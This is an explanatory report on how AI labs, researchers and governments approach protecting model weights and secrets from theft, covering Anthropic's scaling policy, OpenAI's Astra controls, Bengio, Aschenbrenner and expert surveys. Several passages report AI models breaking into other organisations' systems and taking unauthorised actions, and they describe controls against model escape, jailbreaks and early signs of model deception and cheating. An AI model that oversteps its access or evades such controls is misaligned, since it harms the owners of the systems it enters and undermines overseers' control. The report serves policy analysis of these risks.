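Nevo's example of 50 employees gives a rough estimate of the rule's effect. The 64 percent chance of a theft assumed that one dishonest person was enough. Under the rule a theft would take two, and the chance that at least two of the 50 are dishonest is about 26 percent. Those two would also have to find each other without alerting anyone else. The rule does less against a hacker who takes over two accounts from outside, or an employee who gets a careless colleague to approve a request.

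Anthropic also recommended two existing standards for secure software development. Together they create a chain of custody for tracing a model in use back to the company that made it.

Anthropic wanted government to treat AI labs much like critical infrastructure such as banking, with labs and agencies sharing information about attackers. The measures could start as voluntary, then be written into government purchasing contracts and perhaps later into regulation. Anthropic cited as a precedent a 2021 executive order on federal purchasing, which led software companies to invest heavily in secure development to keep their government contracts. Since many labs run their models on the servers of large cloud companies, purchasing rules for those companies would reach much of the AI industry without new legislation.

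This request is firmer than Altman's because a contractor that ignores the rules loses business. Anthropic (2026) has since gone further in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. It proposes that lawmakers count the theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident", in the same class as a catastrophe the model helps cause.

In his reply to the open-weights letter, Dario Amodei emphasised the need for chip controls and action against distillation. These measures would make it harder for a competitor to build or imitate a model, but they would not stop anyone from stealing one.

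### What Anthropic has promised to do itself

Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights*, a reply to the British government, calls the company "a consistent advocate" of stronger security at frontier labs. The company's requests support that description, but its promises about its own conduct have become more cautious.

Anthropic's main promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework dating from September 2023. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company originally committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. It grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), its own scale, which does not correspond to RAND's.

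Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, over concerns about chemical and biological weapons. The security measures it lists include two-party authorisation, controls on the software that employees' computers can run, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The standard originally excluded protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. That same month, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

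Anthropic said that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the model's refusals, was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the model. This reasoning holds if the thief keeps the file private, but publishing it would give everyone unguarded access at once. The exclusion also means that ASL-3 does not cover everything in RAND's SL3, which includes insiders as well as crime syndicates.

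Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it split the policy into two lists. One sets out what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other recommends measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to carry out alone. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, SL4 appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic thinks that labs will probably need security of roughly that level in two situations:

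- A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new chemical or biological weapons.
- AI systems can replace a lab's entire research staff at competitive cost, or speed up AI progress dramatically.

In the second situation, Anthropic also wants labs to restrict what their most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, can do with a model. Its plan for itself is less specific, and includes monitoring all critical AI development inside the company and ambitious research into protection against the best-resourced attackers.

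GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, although it did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic promises to report any gap between its measures and its recommendations, and admitted to one in its August 2026 risk report.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to reach the higher levels of protection. On this last point, Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

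RAND's judgement only partly supports the change, because it is about SL5, and Anthropic has also made SL4 conditional on what others do. The broader argument is that a careful lab that stops while others carry on leaves AI development to careless ones. This argument is stronger for pausing than for security, because a lab that protects its weights prevents the harm their theft would cause, whatever its rivals do. But if a competitor has an equally capable model with weaker defences, the thief will steal that one instead, and the public gains little from the careful lab's spending.

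Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case for their own models, Anthropic will make one too, delaying development if it has to. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and says it may also pause in other cases.

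Anthropic would base the recommended level of security on the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime, so an international agreement could lower the protection each lab needs. Altman's choice between two futures leaves out this possibility.

Anthropic publishes dated goals in a separate roadmap and describes them as public targets, not hard commitments. Its broadest security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic also considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. That is one of its two triggers for SL4, so it could need SL4 months before the improvements are due.

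The roadmap also shows a change of direction on air gaps. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow people down, and that it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had not focused on bringing physical security up to the same level, but added this to its 2027 goals because it was building more of its own data centres.

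### Google DeepMind and Meta

According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has focused instead on the concentration of AI, which he sees as a danger in itself. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Meta still has to protect whatever it has not released, and its data centres are as vulnerable to sabotage as any other company's.

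### The commitments of August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced tighter security in August 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI also acted because of a forthcoming model, Astra. On 7 August it said it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

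OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announces stricter controls for work on such models: isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

These controls took time and computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it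 is a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest training run under the new requirements on 28 August. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was indeed Critical.

OpenAI designed most of these measures to keep a model from escaping. Only the protection and encryption of weights is aimed directly at theft, though isolated networks and fewer standing privileges also make theft harder. Astra also makes theft more dangerous. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of tests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But someone who stole the weights could train those refusals away and would then have a tool for finding unknown flaws in other people's systems.

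Anthropic followed on 31 August, announcing, among other things, that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the move to April, three months before Anthropic knew of the break-ins. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) could give the impression that the break-ins prompted the move, because it mentions the move alongside the pauses that followed them.

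Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms the earlier date. The company's security team had concluded that exposure was growing faster than the defences. Its model Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale the existing controls could not handle. Product teams stopped work on most new features, and some researchers moved temporarily from training to security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return, and most teams had met them by early summer.

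Several of the results relate directly to theft. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to copy out a file of several terabytes.

Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked the tests that outside firms ran on Claude. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, notes in a letter that the earliest break-in happened in April, the month the effort began, and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The office adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. Anthropic replies that its internal security did not contribute, because an outside firm had left an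 internet connection open. That is a fair answer to whether a spy could copy Claude from Anthropic's servers, but it is less reassuring about whether anyone would notice.

### A letter about everyone else's security

On 27 August more than 100 organisations published an open letter on cyber defence. The Irish Times, reprinting a *New York Times* report, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, along with the security firm CrowdStrike and the card companies Visa and Mastercard. The signatories warn that attacks using AI will become far more common and sophisticated, and that hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure are at risk.

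The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* reports that they want all organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority for their leaders and fix the weaknesses in their own software. They ask security firms to help these organisations defend against AI-enabled attacks. They want governments to coordinate the response and, according to the *New York Times* report, help pay for it. They also want leading AI companies to give the defenders of critical infrastructure money, training and access to their models.

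This letter is about protecting everybody from AI-driven attacks, rather than about security at AI labs in particular. Lab heads had been calling for stronger lab security for years, and the letter appeared a day after OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in. In it, the labs are mainly suppliers of defensive tools and organisations that, like any others, should repair their own software. A hospital that did everything the signatories ask would not make OpenAI's weights any harder to steal.

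The two demands support each other. The signatories describe a "defenders' window", a limited time in which defenders can use the best models to repair old weaknesses before attackers have models as good. Someone who stole a model like Astra could end that window early. Better security at the labs would therefore give hospitals and water companies more time to make repairs. They would still need to make them, because the signatories expect models around the world to keep improving anyway.

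### Interest and argument

All these companies would gain from some of what they ask for, and a lab that asks for help with security may be asking the public to protect its investment. GZERO Media reads Altman's article as a request for additional security and funding for data centres, and Altman described what is stolen as intellectual property. There is still a sound argument for public involvement, because other people suffer most of the harm if a thief uses a stolen model for an attack, so a lab that considers only its own losses will spend too little on protection. That could equally justify a subsidy or a rule that makes the lab pay. The case for help is strongest where money is not the main obstacle. For example, governments have intelligence about foreign spies that companies mostly lack.

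Protection from competitors is harder to separate from security, because measures that keep out spies also keep out rivals. There is nothing wrong with that, but strict standards could also hurt smaller labs that cannot afford them. Anthropic has anticipated this complaint, arguing that young labs can manage two-party control and that regulators should spare small developers unnecessary burdens. Its requests on chips and distillation deserve more suspicion, because they would hold back rivals even if Anthropic did nothing to improve its own security.

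A company that sells access to closed models also benefits when people believe that weights are too dangerous to publish. Altman has not argued this as strongly as he might. His 2024 article favoured making open-source models readily available to developers abroad, and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter two years later. Axios describes him as trying to occupy both sides of the divide. The danger of theft is a reason to guard models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but somebody still has to decide which models those are.

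OpenAI delayed its largest training run for the sake of security, and Anthropic stopped work on most new features. These sacrifices are some evidence of how seriously the labs take security, but neither has promised to reach SL4 by a given date. Anthropic says it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have done so. If those bodies applied Anthropic's recommendations to everyone, it would lose its main reason for not promising SL4, because its competitors would have to pay for SL4 too.

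## What do Yoshua Bengio and other AI risk researchers ask for?

Yoshua Bengio and Altman both want stronger security at AI labs, but Bengio wants it mainly to keep dangerous systems under control. Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Since 2023 he has warned that AI could escape human control.

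Bengio makes his clearest request for stronger security in a July 2024 blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He writes that labs need "a rapid transition towards very strong cyber and physical security" as they approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least as good as a human expert at almost any mental task. He adds that people outside the leading labs largely agree about this, and that the labs lack a strong culture of security. The request is one sentence in a long post about other matters, and he doesn't specify a security level or particular measures. It fits with what he had been proposing for a year.

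### Licences and secure laboratories

In July 2023 Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that governments could reduce the danger from AI at four points: who has access to a powerful system, whether it behaves as intended, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. Lab security falls under access. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, compares powerful models with passenger jets, which very few people are allowed to fly. He proposed licensing companies and people who work with highly capable systems, and keeping source code and trained models above some threshold from anyone without a licence. He also proposed an international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set common standards for access and cybersecurity.

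He did not mention the theft of weights, but his scheme would need well-guarded labs to work, because a licence to hold a model means little if unlicensed people can copy it.

Bengio did ask for "highly secure and decentralized laboratories" in the same testimony, but he meant new institutions that would develop defences against rogue AI. He gave more detail a few days later in a statement to an American advisory committee, *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023). The laboratories would be independent non-profits, funded mostly by governments. They would do classified research, share it only within their network, and work closely with the national security services of a coalition of democracies. But he thought the most urgent step was to talk to China about common principles for managing AI.

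It is hard to make such a network both secure and decentralised. Bengio wanted laboratories in several countries partly so that the work would survive if democracy failed in one of them. But each laboratory that holds classified results gives spies another way in, as would each of Altman's proposed overseas data centres.

By October 2024 Bengio was also considering what should happen to the existing labs. Bengio (2024) argues in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that governments need substantial visibility into frontier AI and control over it, partly to keep a lab's most powerful system away from malicious people. He thought nationalisation unlikely for the time being. He also raised the possibility of a partnership in which most frontier work would take place under a "secured governmental umbrella" while companies sold safe products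 derived from it. He expected this to help secure the most advanced models. Altman had asked the government to help protect the labs' work, but under this arrangement the government would also have a large part in directing that work.

### Why a treaty would need guarded weights

Bengio's main argument for lab security is about treaties. Countries will agree to limit dangerous AI only if each can check that the others comply, but software is easy to change and hide. Advanced chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. Bengio therefore hopes for chips that run only code approved by an authority that all sides have chosen. A country that signed the treaty could not then secretly train a forbidden model on those chips.

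Chip controls are not enough if labs fail to secure their code and weights. Someone who stole a finished model wouldn't need to train one, and Bengio points out that using or fine-tuning such a model is cheap and doesn't require the latest chips.

How much a theft would weaken the treaty depends on what the thief wants to do. A criminal group needs only a few copies of a model to commit fraud, so chip controls would hardly hinder it. A state that wanted to automate its AI research would need far more hardware. Bengio expects the tens of thousands of chips used to train a capable model could afterwards run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of AI workers. A state without that many chips could not run as many workers, even if it had stolen the weights.

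Bengio concedes that control through chips could fail if someone discovers how to train AI with far less computing power. If a frontier lab made that discovery, the treaty would depend on how well the lab could keep it secret. He does not present chip controls or any other single measure as a complete solution, and wants many overlapping defences.

Bengio was still stressing cooperation between countries in 2026, in response to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*).

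### What happens to safeguards after a theft

Bengio also worries that a developer loses control of a model once other people have the file. He makes this point about open-weight models, whose developers cannot fix flaws discovered after release, but it applies equally to stolen ones. He compares releasing a dangerous model to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He thinks elected governments, not company chief executives, should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish. His concern is mainly with future models. In 2024 he thought open release might still do more good than harm, because models did not yet seem capable of catastrophe.

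The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the technical part of this argument. Bengio chaired it, but it summarises the work of about 100 experts, so its findings are not simply his opinions. It gives poor cybersecurity as an example of a "risk factor", because weak security could make an AI system easier for malicious people to obtain and misuse.

The report also covers attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself. Unlike the monitoring and refusals that Nevo discussed, this safeguard might survive a theft, because even a stolen copy would lack the knowledge. Researchers have so far struggled to make such changes reliably withstand further training. They are also developing ways to tell whether one model is a modified or distilled version of another, which might help a lab prove a theft but would not get the model back.

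The report is more reserved than Bengio about what governments should do. For example, it leaves open whether some open-weight models should face stricter testing or be exempt from regulation. Speaking for himself before the report's launch, Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people could no longer be in total denial about them. He was talking about early signs of deception and cheating in AI models, not theft.

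### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher whose essay Cowen linked to, made a much longer case for lab security in June 2024. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that American labs were handing the key to AGI to the Chinese Communist Party. He thought AGI might arrive around 2027 and would decide which country dominated militarily. He complained that the labs said they were building AGI but protected it no better than ordinary start-ups protect their work.

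Aschenbrenner thinks many clever people underestimate spies. He says that states and less capable attackers have, among other things, broken into an air-gapped nuclear weapons programme and altered Google's source code. He also describes the case of an engineer charged with stealing AI code from Google, whose security he considered probably the best of any AI lab's. According to the indictment, the engineer pasted the code into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner believes the engineer was caught only because he then did several other careless things, such as starting a prominent company in China.

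Aschenbrenner also quotes Andreessen's comparison of OpenAI's security to Swiss cheese as straightforward support, without mentioning that Andreessen had called every part of his own argument absurd.

#### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both model weights and algorithmic secrets. He did not think the weights of 2024 mattered much, because GPT-4 would be of little use to China without the recipe for making it. He most feared that China would steal a model capable of doing AI research just before an "intelligence explosion", in which such models rapidly build better ones. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, and both countries would race ahead with little time for safety. He wanted work on protecting weights to begin immediately, because it would need new hardware and differently designed data centres, which take years to develop.

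He considered protecting algorithmic secrets more urgent, since labs were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI. He expected that simply enlarging existing models would stop working once labs ran out of training data, and that whoever solved this problem would gain a decisive advantage.

Aschenbrenner also tried to estimate what the secrets were worth. He reckoned that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a similar estimate, which works out at about 2.8. Over four years, his rate gives a factor of 100 and theirs a factor of 64. He guessed that American export controls made computing power perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs. If so, a year's worth of leaked methods would roughly cancel the effect of the controls.

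He claimed that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or separation between teams. They talked at parties in San Francisco, he said, and a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million to change employer. He still thought labs could protect the secrets, because probably only a few dozen people at a lab needed to know the crucial details of any one breakthrough. He gave the example of quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could, according to people in the industry he had spoken to, give it away in an hour's conversation.

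Trading firms show that short secrets can be kept, but they mainly have to hide them from competitors. Aschenbrenner expects labs to face intelligence services, which he says would require much stronger measures.

#### Why he wants the government involved

Aschenbrenner thought private labs could protect themselves against ordinary economic espionage by adopting the practices of secretive hedge funds, but could not withstand China if stealing AGI became its top priority. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that China would probably get the weights despite an all-out private effort, and that reducing the chance of theft below 10 percent would more or less require a government project.

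His reason is that the government has powers and knowledge that companies lack. It can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison, and draw on the National Security Agency's experience with state attackers. He wants air-gapped data centres guarded like the most secure military bases, and researchers working in rooms built for classified material. Data centres that only run models would need the same protection as those that train them, since they also hold the weights.

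This supports government involvement more strongly than government control, since the state could help protect a private lab without owning it, as Khosla wanted. Government protection can also fail. Aschenbrenner's list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He acknowledges that the government's record is imperfect, but sees no other institution that could do the job.

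#### Is the loss of speed worth it?

Aschenbrenner answers the objection that strict security would slow American labs down. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown may lose business to its competitors, so no lab wants to go first. But he argues that the country does better if all of them accept it, because it would keep an advantage built at 90 percent of full speed instead of losing all of it to theft.

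Aschenbrenner compares two extremes, perfect secrecy and total theft. If American labs make 100 units of progress, China makes none of its own, and half of the American progress leaks, the lead is 50 units. Security that cuts American progress to 90 units would still increase the lead if it reduced the leaked share from 50 percent to below about 44 percent. That is a modest improvement, so his conclusion can hold even if security is far from perfect. But if only a tenth was leaking before, the lead was already 90 units, and the same slowdown would cancel the gain even from perfect secrecy. The argument therefore depends on how much is leaking now, which Aschenbrenner asserts but cannot measure.

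Others had told him that America would stay ahead even if its secrets leaked. He replied that the length of the lead matters, because a country that is one or two years ahead could pause for extra safety research, but one that is only one or two months ahead could not.

### How his forecasts look in late 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but no public evidence appears to settle whether he was right. Successful spies have good reason to keep their thefts secret, and people don't yet agree on which breakthroughs will prove to be key.

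One possible test of the prediction is how far China has caught up. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they could defend their secrets. He also expected the gap between the best closed models and open ones to grow, because labs had stopped publishing their methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found instead that the gap had narrowed. It put leading closed models less than a year ahead of leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, and noted that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had performed comparably to leading closed models.

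The growing gap that Aschenbrenner predicted had therefore not appeared by early 2026. This doesn't refute him, because he had made an exception in case labs leaked their secrets immediately. Theft would explain the narrow gap, but so would distillation, independent discovery or hiring experienced researchers. The comparison is also between open and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones, and OpenAI, an American company, has published open-weight models too.

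His forecast that AI would become every intelligence agency's top priority is even harder to check from outside. He expected foreign governments to "wake up to AGI" within a few years, so it may also be too early to judge. The same is true of his suggestion that AGI might arrive in 2027. He also predicted that the US government would eventually demand a security crackdown, but thought this might happen only when superintelligence was close.

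### A national lead or control over dangerous systems

Aschenbrenner wants secure labs so that America can keep its lead, whereas Bengio wants them so that governments can prevent misuse and loss of control. They differ partly in emphasis. Aschenbrenner values the lead partly because it gives labs time to make their systems safe, and he also wants security to keep models away from terrorists. Bengio believes that democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies do, and calls the competition with China a "tragic dilemma".

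Bengio and Aschenbrenner differ more over the race to AGI. Aschenbrenner assumes there will be a race and wants America to win it by a comfortable margin. Bengio warns that hurrying to reach AGI before an adversary could greatly increase the danger of losing control of it and the threat to democracy. He argues that if a system escapes control, it will no longer matter which country built it.

They also differ over whom to guard against. Aschenbrenner mainly wants to keep secrets from China and other hostile states. Bengio fears abuse by any person, company or government that controls a sufficiently powerful system, including those who built it. A lab could satisfy Aschenbrenner while answering only to its own government. Bengio would add independent scientists and representatives of the public to its board, and give trusted outside researchers access to its code. Because wider access increases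 the insider threat, he suggests technical controls to stop these researchers from taking the code with them.

A credible treaty with China would give Aschenbrenner less reason to fear a race, though he would still want to keep powerful models from terrorists. It would give Bengio more reason to demand security, because a leak could undermine the treaty. He would also want to share some safety research with other countries, such as ways to test how dangerous a model is, while holding back work that would make models more capable.

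### What surveys of experts show

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues ran the best-known survey on these questions, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them (55.4 percent) replied. Some statements were optional, so fewer people answered those.

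| What labs should do | Answers | Agreed | Strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take adequate measures against state or industrial espionage | 38 | 97.4% | 71.1% |
| Have a plan for security incidents | 39 | 97.4% | 79.5% |
| Share information about threats and incidents with each other | 38 | 92.1% | 52.6% |
| Match security to their models' capabilities, eventually equalling or exceeding intelligence agencies | 51 | 88.2% | 58.8% |
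| Have at least two people make critical decisions about models | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| Follow information-security standards adapted to AI | 51 | 78.4% | 60.8% |
| Track all copies of powerful models' weights | 39 | 76.9% | 46.2% |

"Agreed" includes people who agreed strongly. The figure for security standards is lower partly because seven of the 51 respondents said they did not know.

Average agreement across all 50 statements in the survey was 85.2 percent, so support for security on the level of intelligence agencies was only slightly above average. More respondents agreed with the statement on espionage, but it mentioned only "adequate" measures, which few people would oppose. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. The statements also did not specify when labs should do these things, so one respondent may have meant immediately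 and another only when AGI was near.

Respondents were more divided on whether labs should avoid open-sourcing powerful models unless they can show that it is safe. Of the 51 respondents, 13.7 percent disagreed, one of the highest rates of disagreement in the survey. Only one of the 38 who answered the question on espionage disagreed that labs should protect against it. So some people who objected to limits on open models apparently still wanted labs to guard against spies.

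Bengio remarked that people outside the leading labs agree about security. The survey also covered people inside AI labs, who made up about half of the respondents. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average support for protection against espionage was 1.68, almost the same as civil society's 1.67. Their average for security on the level of intelligence agencies was 1.28, compared with civil society's 1.73, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. If labs were badly protected, it was probably not because these employees opposed security in principle. However, they may not have been typical of their companies, because Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew.

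*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to identify which measures should come first. Participants rated a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as most important. Better sharing of information about threats came second, encryption that protects weights while a model is running came fourth, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights came eighth.

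The participants also ranked measures by cost-effectiveness. A public collection of security tools and guidance came first, followed by specifications for the most demanding kind of red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Research into how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on came fifth. This is close to Bengio's concern about control, and shows that by 2026 security specialists were also treating the model itself as a possible attacker.

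This was a smaller group, and it answered a different question, so the results cannot show whether support for security has grown since 2023. Three of the people who ran the exercise also had a financial interest in the outcome because they work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI labs. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and say that independent reviewers checked for bias. The conflict matters most for the high ranking of red-teaming specifications, from which Irregular could profit directly, and less for the deterrence strategy, which only a government could carry out.

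## What have governments and legislators demanded?

Much of what Altman, Anthropic and Aschenbrenner ask for depends on governments, because a company cannot deter foreign spies or make its competitors meet a standard. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that bind frontier developers. The US federal government has authority over most of the leading labs and employs many of the people who know most about state attackers, but it has relied mainly on voluntary promises. Members of Congress from both parties have sent the labs letters with pointed questions about theft, which the labs are not obliged to answer.

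### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI developers. The companies promised to test their models and to protect the weights of models they had not released. They remained free to publish weights, and the commitments included no penalty for protecting unreleased weights poorly.

Joe Biden came closer to imposing an obligation that October. His executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report how they protected their weights. A lab could have reported weak protection and still complied, but officials would have known. Donald Trump rescinded the order after he took office in January 2025.

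The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, describes Biden's order as a step towards "an onerous regulatory regime". The plan consists mainly of instructions to federal agencies, so it does not bind the labs. Some of these concern security in a broad sense. For example, intelligence agencies are to collect information on foreign AI projects, and several departments are to organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and other faults. The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer.

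The plan may also discourage states from imposing their own duties. It opposes sending AI-related federal funds to states with burdensome AI regulations, though it accepts "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". A state that wanted strict security rules for labs would not know in advance whether Washington would consider those rules burdensome or prudent.

In his executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump named protection from foreign adversaries as an aim and told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with the developers of "covered frontier models". A law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), lists protecting American intellectual property from exploitation by adversaries among the order's purposes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial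 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) includes the same aim and emphasises partnership with companies.

Another law firm, Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), sees some continuity with the 2023 commitments. It advises developers to consider setting aside up to 30 days before a release for government access to the model. Officials who test a model for 30 days should learn a good deal about what it can do, but they will not learn how easily someone could steal it unless they also inspect the lab.

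The administration has kept its finished framework private, which has annoyed smaller labs, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* after a White House meeting with leading AI companies on 4 August. On the same day, Senator Warner's office announced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) that five Senate Democrats were asking the administration to explain its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security. While the framework stays private, outsiders cannot check whether it includes any request for labs to protect their weights. If it describes particular defences, there is a good reason to keep those secret, since attackers could read them too, but that reason does not apply to the general standards.

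### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers" of control that the signatories want at each company:

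- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and makes sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

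All four layers deal with what a company's models might do, and none mentions theft from the company. The signatories therefore promised less on theft than developers had in 2023. An auditor who examined whether a model could escape from a test environment might well find a weakness that a thief could also use, but the accord does not require auditors to ask who can copy the weights.

The signatories may also have promised little on the subjects they did cover. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, notes that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The former official says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise, and finds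 the word "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly about standards. That reading is slightly harsh, because the signatories also write that each of their companies is "committed to doing this". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and companies do not have to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out.

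The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Their companies run data centres that hold other developers' models, so an agreement about theft would have needed their signatures. The signatories left open the possibility of binding rules, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

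Bank regulators have been firmer with banks, which could be victims of AI-driven attacks, than the White House has been with AI developers. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves.

### A restriction that did bind

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary cooperation, the administration suspended Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos was good at finding security holes in software, and Fable was a version of it with extra safeguards. According to *Lawmakers Demand Answers*, from Representative Liccardo's office, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it was using its power to control exports of technology that officials believe could reach a foreign military or spy agency.

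The government had lifted the controls by 17 July, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to a video caption in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). The episode therefore lasted five weeks at most, and the company made changes without officials needing a new law.

The suspension concerned who could use the models, and the added safeguards would not have worked once a model was stolen. But the stated fear, that a model might reach a foreign military or spy agency, applies at least as much to stolen weights. The Commerce Department could conceivably restrict a badly guarded model until the lab improves its defences, on the grounds that the model is likely to leave the country. It is uncertain whether the courts would accept that use of export law.

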